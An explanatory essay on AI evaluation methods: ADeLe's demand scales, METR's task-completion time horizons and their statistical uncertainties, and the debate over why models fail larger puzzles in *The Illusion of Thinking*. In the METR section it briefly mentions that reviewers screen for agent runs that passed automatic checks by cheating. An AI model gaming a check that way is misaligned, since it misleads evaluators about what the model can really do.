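A scale based on other models' failures may shift whenever new models appear. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces 18 rubrics that describe what solving an item requires. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it.

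Each rubric has levels from 0, for no demand, to 5+, with three example items per level. One item can have very different levels on different scales. In a classic test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble may require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

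To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb: about one person in 10 can solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4. They did not calibrate the levels against actual success rates. They also intend the ratios between levels to be meaningful, so that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2, and say that doubling the demand should halve the log odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate). This doesn't fit a curve that crosses 50%, because the log odds are zero there and repeated halving never brings a positive number to zero. The order of the levels is therefore easier to defend than the ratios between them.

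The researchers applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and named the resulting collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Rating every item on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make them.

Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 ratings, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item where their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took a majority vote. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree exactly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones. Average agreement was 0.83 among the human raters before discussion, and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's.

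Values above 0.7 usually count as good agreement, but small differences between raters lower the index only slightly. By its standard formula, two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would score 0.83. The check makes it unlikely that GPT-4o often confuses an easy item with a very demanding one, but it is weaker evidence that the model can tell level 3 from level 4. Another limitation is that the raters already knew the project well.

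### From demand levels to an ability score

Most items involve more than one demand. A chemistry question may need knowledge, arithmetic and careful reading, so a model's failure on it doesn't show which of these the model lacked. To draw a curve for one demand, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items in which no other demand has a higher level. For logical reasoning at level 3, they would keep an item that also needs level 2 mathematics, but drop one that needs level 5 chemistry.

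This rule removes the worst confusions but not all of them. An item's other demands can go up to 2 at level 2 and up to 5 at level 5, so a curve for knowledge of chemistry could fall partly because the harder items also need more reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's supplement that the selection depends on which demands tend to occur together in the collection, and that this could make the curves less accurate.

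They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates at each level. All levels count equally, except that those with fewer than 100 items count for less. The researchers also add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half of the total weight. The fitted curve therefore always falls, even if a model does equally well at all five levels or better on the hard items. A flat or rising profile is visible only in the original success rates.

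The model's ability on a scale is the area under its fitted curve, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call capability. If the curve starts close to 100%, this area nearly equals the level at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 then solves about half the items at level 4, so it is not reliable at that level.

In the paper's 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method by measuring knowledge of natural sciences in Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. The selection rule leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items. The model solves 62% of them, and its ability is 4.3. The researchers then consider repeating each of the 699 level 5 items 500 times. Almost the whole test would then consist of level 5 items, and the model's average would fall below 40%. Its success rate at each level would not change, so the curve and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

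The curve is unaffected because the extra items are exact copies. New items could change it, especially at the top, where the 5+ level includes everything from very hard to nearly impossible. Much harder items added to the benchmark would also have to go in this level, where they would lower the success rate and so the curve. Ability therefore depends on which items each level has, but not on how many.

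### What the scores explain

Benchmarks meant to test mathematical reasoning can give one model very different results. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained on the output of a larger one, solves 90.5% of GSM8K's school word problems, 61.8% of the easier problems in OlymMATH, and only 13.3% of the harder ones. The two sets of OlymMATH problems have similar demands on most scales, but the harder set requires more logical, quantitative and inductive reasoning, often at levels 4 and 5. The model's abilities on these scales are between 4.2 and 4.5, so the harder set is at or beyond its limit. A modest increase in demand can therefore cause a large drop in accuracy.

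The scores also help explain the model's 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems, but far more knowledge of natural and applied sciences. Someone who treated GPQA as a pure reasoning test would underestimate the model's reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mismatch throughout ADeLe. None of its benchmarks both covers a wide range of levels on the abilities it claims to measure and keeps other demands low. MedCalcBench, for example, claims to test medical calculation, but its items vary more in how much searching through patient information they require than in how much medical calculation they require.

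The curves of the 15 tested models suggest that different ways of improving a model raise different abilities. Larger models had higher scores on the knowledge scales. Models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering did better at logic, quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and understanding other minds. The finding about understanding other minds is tentative because only about 300 items in the collection required it at all.

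### Easy items in a bundle

A benchmark designer can make an item harder by combining several easy questions and giving credit only if every answer is right. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation, and give the example of ten simple additions that count as one item. If a model gets each addition right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right about 60% of the time. With twenty additions, the figure drops to about 36%, even though the individual additions are no harder.

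If the benchmark's harder levels put more sums in each task, its performance curve will understate how advanced a sum the model can do. ADeLe's volume scale is meant to account for this. If a task of ten additions is level 1 for quantitative reasoning but level 2 for volume, the selection rule excludes it from the quantitative curve at level 1 because its volume level is higher.

Bundled items still provide a useful measure of reliability over a longer piece of work. An accountant who needs all ten sums to be right cares about the 60% chance of that, not the 95% accuracy on each sum. But a benchmark that presents the bundled score as a measure of mathematical reasoning is misleading.

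### Predicting success on new benchmarks

If the scales capture what makes items hard, they should help predict a model's results on items it hasn't attempted. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to predict success from ADeLe's 19 scores. These are the 18 demand levels and unguessability, which is the chance that a random guess would be wrong. For comparison, they trained a language model to predict success from the text of each question.

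Like Al-Haque and Johnson's study, the table shows the chance that a program ranks a solved item above a failed one. Guessing would give 50%. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with the more accurate models weighted more heavily.

| Information used | New items from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 scores | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| Text of the question | 84% | 79% | 69% |
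| 16 scores, without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 83% | 80% | 73% |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 74% | 70% | 64% |

The demand scores predict success no better than the program that read the text on familiar tasks, but they predict it better on unseen benchmarks. Their predicted chances of success on those benchmarks were also off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the program. This is good evidence that the scales measure something that carries over from one benchmark to another.

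It is less clear whether the scores capture 18 separate abilities. On unseen benchmarks, the three scores for how unusual, long and guessable an item is achieve, alone, more than half of the full set's improvement over guessing. Leaving them out lowers the result by only two points, probably because they overlap with the other scores. A program can therefore predict failures fairly well without identifying which ability the model lacks.

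The drop was also larger for some of the strongest models. The figure for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, fell from 85% on familiar tasks to 71% on unseen benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 88% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, which left few failures by strong models to learn from.

They also compared ADeLe with Bloom's six levels, using a simple formula that combines the gaps between a model's abilities and an item's demands. The figure was 76% with ADeLe's scales and 70% with Bloom's levels. Bloom's levels therefore have some use in predicting what models will get wrong, but a single scale for the kind of thinking leaves out much of what matters.

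### Limits and later work

The 15 models are now old. The weakest is OpenAI's Babbage-002 and the strongest is o1, and all 15 were available by early 2025. Since o1 solved 84% of the collection, newer models would probably be near the top of many of the scales.

Extending the fitted curve beyond the hardest items doesn't solve this problem. Some of the 15 models have abilities above 5, although the rubrics have no separate levels beyond 5+. These values depend on the curve's S-shape and on the artificial point at level 20, so the difference between an ability of 6 and one of 7 may reflect the fitting method more than the models. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ items into levels from 5 to 10+. The project's web page, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), lists the original 16,108 items.

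The collection is also text-only, and few of its items require a model to act over many steps or respond to a changing situation. A model's ADeLe profile is therefore limited evidence of how well it performs as an agent.

Other researchers have begun to build on the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small sets of items, so that evaluating a model costs less. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) combines ADeLe's demand levels with measures of a model's propensities, or what it tends to do rather than what it can do.

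*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) deals with the missing calibration. It starts from items with known human results, estimates what share of the world's population would solve each one, and converts that share into a difficulty level. This would give the rule of thumb about one person in 10 or 100 an empirical basis. However, test-takers are rarely typical of the world's population. The method uses a language model to help adjust for the difference, so the new levels are also partly a language model's estimate.

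### How many items a level needs

Even with perfect difficulty levels, a curve can have the wrong shape by chance. The items at each level are a sample of all the items that could have been there, and another sample would give a somewhat different success rate. For a success rate p on n items, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 50 items and a success rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model's true rate at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Four times as many items would halve the margin to 7 points. Running the model repeatedly on the same 50 items helps much less, because it only averages out the variation between runs and can't show how the model would do on other items. The calculated margin also understates the uncertainty if the items are related, as when ten questions refer to the same passage.

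Comparing two levels is harder than measuring one, since both success rates are uncertain. With 50 items at each level and success rates near 60%, the margin for the difference is about 19 points, so a drop from 60% to 45% could easily be due to chance.

If a model is equally good at three difficulty levels, its curve will fall steadily by chance one time in six, ignoring ties, and rise steadily just as often. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a maze test to 496 people and found that 13% did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Some of these people may have used a strategy that suits difficult mazes, but each person attempted only 23 mazes, so chance could account for many of the rising curves.

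## Human working time as the difficulty scale

ADeLe's levels have no everyday unit, so an ability of 4.3 gives an employer little idea of what work a model could take on. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the Berkeley non-profit METR, introduced a more familiar scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

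The horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR's tasks are specified, checked by a program, and drawn mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has to be a coherent piece of work, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than one 1,000-hour task. A typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

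METR measures a task's length by paying professionals with about five years' experience to complete it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality checks.

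The model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for runs that passed the automatic check by cheating, and METR fits the logistic curve from the first section to the results, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. The logarithm makes every doubling of length an equal step in difficulty, whether from 5 to 10 minutes or from 5 to 10 hours. Tasks from large families of similar tasks each count for less, so four variants of one task together have the weight of two unrelated tasks.

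The model's 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a β of 2, it is half.

### From seven months to sixteen hours

The 2025 study found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR replaced the original 170 tasks with a suite of 228, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new task suite and random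 variation between runs.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the model is close to the suite's ceiling. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails.

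In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR expects to take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

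### The gap between the two horizons

The 50% and 80% horizons are two points on the curve, so their ratio measures how steeply the curve falls. A ratio close to 1 would mean an almost vertical drop.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.23 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
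| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

The first three rows use the original suite. Apart from METR's 86 minutes for Claude Opus 4, their figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a running LessWrong post. The last row uses the January 2026 suite and follows from METR's March 2026 research note on its own modelling assumptions. The note also describes a mistake, corrected that month, that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The mistake affects only the first three ratios.

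Claude Opus 4.6's headline figure is 12 hours, but an office that wants the work done correctly four times out of five can only give it tasks that take a person a little over an hour.

### If every minute carries the same risk

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each unit of human time. The idea is easiest to follow with separate steps. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that its mistakes are independent, and that any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then:

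chance of success = p × p × … × p = p^n

If p is 99%, the chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps and to 25% after about 138. It passes 80% after about 22 steps, which is 0.32 of 69. This ratio doesn't depend on how good the agent is. Solving p^n = 0.8 and p^n = 0.5 for n gives ln 0.8 / ln p steps and ln 0.5 / ln p steps. When we divide one by the other, ln p cancels:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

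If longer tasks have proportionally more steps, the same ratio applies to time. The 50% horizon is then like a half-life, and each additional stretch of that length halves the chance of success.

All four measured ratios are below 0.32. With a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of almost four hours. The two curves differ on both sides of the 12-hour point:

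| Human time | METR's fitted curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

The model does worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts and better on long ones. The same pattern appears when METR fits a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival times, so it isn't just a side effect of fitting a logistic curve. On a Weibull curve, a shape value of 1 means a constant rate. METR's figures for that fit imply a 50% horizon of about 11 hours and an 80% horizon of about 68 minutes, which corresponds to a shape value of about 0.5. With that value, a task four times as long has only twice the accumulated risk of failure.

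### Why the curve might be flatter

One possible reason is that the agent's risk of failing really falls as it works. Most fatal mistakes may happen early, such as misunderstanding the task, or the agent may notice and repair later ones. Following a model's execution step by step can test this more directly than comparing success rates at different task lengths.

Another is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for the agent. Suppose that half of all tasks suit the agent badly and have a half-life of 1 hour, while the rest suit it well and have a half-life of 32 hours. The failure rate is constant within each kind, but the combined success rate falls to 80% at about 42 minutes and 50% at about 3 hours 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the kind that suits the agent, so the curve levels off.

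There is good evidence for such differences. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task, six runs would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. A model's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by a curve that uses only task length and assumes independent runs. Many failures therefore depend on which task the model gets, and repeating the attempt won't help.

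A few failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the fitted curve. The logistic formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a task that takes a person seconds, so if the model does fail one, the whole curve has to become shallower to account for it. METR tested this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 80% horizon rose to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon more than doubled, to at least 0.22.

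The apparent flattening from one generation of models to the next may therefore be partly an artefact. METR found that its predictions for unseen families of tasks were most accurate when it gave all models the same slope. With a shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons are about 8 hours 20 minutes and 96 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. That is close to the older models' ratios but well below the 0.32 expected from a constant failure rate, so a constant rate still describes the suite as a whole poorly.

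The difference matters most to users who need high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's fitted curve implies about 19 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, arguing that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but users could not tell from a similar growth rate whether to believe the 10-minute or the 19-second figure.

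### How much depends on the choice of curve

METR's note compares the standard fit with about ten alternatives, including simple moving averages and curves that allow occasional failures on trivial tasks. For recent models, reasonable choices lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR answers the objection that its results depend on the formula by pointing out that most of these alternatives stay within the published confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that this is a weak test.

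Several of the alternatives predicted unseen tasks about as well as the standard fit, so the data don't show which shape is right. The choice matters most for the strongest models, because they fail few of the suite's tasks and the right-hand side of their curves therefore depends heavily on the chosen formula. Weaker models fail many long tasks, and those failures determine that part of the curve.

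### How well people's times are known

The January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Only 5 of them have measured human times, and the other 26 have estimates. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take three.

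Errors of this size do not cancel out, because the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be overestimated, and a model that solves them gets credit for more difficulty than it faced. METR tried to correct for this by adding further noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. With this correction, the standard curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, which again raises the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, this time to 0.17. The correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction in the 50% horizon between zero and 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, so the long horizons are not due to a few wildly overestimated tasks.

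METR also averages only the successful attempts, which has the opposite effect, because people who gave up or ran out of time would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for the failed attempts and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%. On the other hand, METR's contractors start without the background knowledge an employee would have, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. It says its times probably overstate what an expert who knew the project would need.

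The growth trend is much more robust than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it could distort the trend. For example, if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened.

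### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

Using human time as the difficulty scale also requires assuming that difficulty rises consistently with task length. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and comparing it with the human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

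Their revised curves, which allow for this flat stretch, predicted unseen results better than a logistic curve with a common slope. The largest changes were for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's horizons and were closer to them than the revised horizons were. METR's chart may therefore rank models well by ability even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

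The kind of task also changes with length. The January 2026 suite combines 66 very short tasks, 157 from a broader collection and 5 from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that involve optimising a result. A model that is unusually good at optimisation will seem to have a long horizon if optimisation tasks are common among the long ones. This appears to have happened with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks, which include all of RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task at which Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded.

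Contamination would be another explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions, and says that its confidence intervals already include this uncertainty. METR calculates those intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from its own suite, so they measure how much the result depends on which of these tasks were used. But if optimisation tasks are over-represented among the suite's long tasks, they will tend to be over-represented in the samples too.

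Outside software, human working time can be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a model. METR found similar growth in time horizons in several other fields, though the horizons themselves were very different. But Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between human time and models' success on video understanding tasks, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. In such fields the curve would be nearly flat, and a small change in its height could move the 50% horizon from minutes to days.

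### Benchmark hours and office hours

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolation converts models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR's units. The extrapolated 80% horizon for the best models on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, so that estimate would be about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the extrapolated horizon is still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

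METR did not make these measurements, and 26.7 hours is well beyond the range it considers reliable. METR also says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can check. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason not to use the horizon as a forecast of everyday work, but it provides little evidence about whether the horizon is accurate for the kind of task METR tests.

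Some of the gap may come from tasks that no model could complete, an objection that Naam also discusses. These tasks strongly affect an 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of requests at every length are impossible, perhaps because a necessary file no longer exists. To reach 80% overall, the model has to succeed on 94% of the rest. If its failure rate per unit of task length is constant on those, its 80% horizon would shrink to about a quarter of its length, even though the model was no worse at any task it could do.

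## What makes a curve fall

Most performance curves fall, and the obvious explanation is that the hard items are beyond the model's ability. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical case, in which three small language models averaged 67.1% on level 1 of the MATH competition problems and 17.9% on level 5. It also reports a smaller fall on GSM8K's school word problems, from 91.2% for solutions with one or two calculation steps to 66.7% for those with seven or more.

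Curves like these have at least four possible causes. An evaluator can test for each one by changing something about the task.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do what a hard item requires | Give it one difficult step alone, with plenty of room to work | It still fails |
| Small errors add up over a longer task | Supply the method and check each step from a correct starting point | Single steps nearly always succeed, but long chains fail |
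| The test sets a limit, such as a maximum answer length | Remove the limit or accept a different form of answer | Success returns |
| A familiar pattern stops working | Compare familiar and unfamiliar items that need the same work | Success drops on the unfamiliar ones |

### Unreadable answers and calculation slips

In Galeone and colleagues' test, an answer counted only if it was correct and in valid JSON, a data format that other programs can read. With simple instructions, Gemma 2 9B, one of the three models, answered 88.4% of GSM8K correctly but scored 0%, because it wrapped every answer in formatting marks that the checking program couldn't handle. The researchers used another language model to rewrite the instructions, which prevented most such failures.

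If formatting spoiled 20% of the correct answers at every MATH level, the models would have solved about 84% of the problems at level 1 and 22% at level 5, and the fall would be just as steep in proportion. Formatting makes the fall steeper only if it spoils a larger share of the correct answers at the hard levels, which is plausible here. Answers to advanced problems probably contain more fractions, roots and formulas, and the usual notation for these uses backslashes that can make JSON invalid. Answers were also limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which may have cut off some long solutions. The researchers attribute the fall to problem difficulty because all three models show it, but all three also had the same format and token limit. Scoring correctness separately from formatting at each level would show how much of the fall is mathematical.

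*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that checks the working as well as the answer. It has 150 templates for engineering problems, and each template generates versions with different numbers. The program that writes a problem also computes its milestones, the intermediate quantities on the way to the answer. Eleven models answered 15 versions of each template, and each additional milestone raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth. For a model that gets 5% of problems wrong, five more milestones would raise the error rate to about 12%. This trend is an average across the models and was clear in only three of them individually.

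This trend could arise because slips accumulate or because longer problems need harder ideas. To separate the two explanations, three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models. Calculation slips were the most common error for every model. Conceptual errors, such as a wrong formula, were more common on harder problems than on easy ones, so both causes probably contribute. Supplying the governing equations helped only the weakest of three models, gpt-oss-20b, whose score rose by 6.8 points. Part of that gain came because fewer responses hit the maximum length without giving an answer.

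The length limit also affected the ranking. GLM-5.3 came seventh, but 99 of its responses were empty because it had reached the limit. It would rank first if only responses with an answer counted, although that would overstate its performance if the missing answers were to the hardest problems.

### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

A public argument about why performance curves fall began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles get larger.

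| Puzzle | Goal | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | More disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping forwards | More checkers |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | More pairs |
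| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | More blocks |

A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A simulator checked every move, so the researchers could see where a solution first went wrong. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per run. They also compared two reasoning models with versions that answer without a long chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

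In the comparison, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better on the smallest puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on the largest. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise.

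Part of the steepness comes from plotting success against the number of disks, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 60% with nine, 36% with ten and only 2% with twelve. The curve would fall this steeply even though every move was equally hard.

But a constant error rate can't explain all of the results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. An error every 40 moves would ruin more than half of attempts at the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost perfectly. Its error rate per move must therefore have been higher on the larger puzzles, perhaps because it had more disks to keep track of.

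The researchers also gave the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes, so the models probably weren't failing because they couldn't find the method.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the collapse came mainly from the design of the test. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000. A 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, so no model could have written one out, however good it was at the puzzle. Lawsen also cited a model that stopped listing moves and wrote that it was doing so to keep the answer from getting too long.

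When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate. The program is also a standard textbook example, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Still, the result distinguishes knowing the method from writing out 32,767 moves without a mistake.

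River Crossing had a more serious fault. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the original study counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. In Blocks World, the instructions asked for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than a valid one, but the simulator accepted any valid solution.

Shojaee and colleagues have since removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They still argue that the collapse is real, because it starts at smaller sizes. With ten disks, for example, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 of the 1,023 moves. This is a strong reply to the argument about output limits, because a model that had only run out of output space would have made correct moves until it stopped. In River Crossing, performance mostly collapsed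 at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

The researchers also tested whether the collapse came from the randomness with which models normally pick each token. With this randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles.

### Reruns and newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To shorten each answer, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and continued from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. They concluded that answer length was not the main problem and that the models have a real weakness with complex puzzles.

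The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Splitting the solution into short answers doesn't reduce the number of moves that must be right. A model with 99% accuracy per move would complete all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle only about 8% of the time, with or without the split.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) also divides the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, but collects answers for each move until one leads by a set number of votes. The method solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. A model can therefore make the individual moves, as long as something corrects the occasional error before the next move.

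When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable River Crossing puzzles, it did far better than the models in Apple's study. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take close to 200 crossings. It did worst with only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same two trips. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, very few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a curve plotted against it would be misleading.

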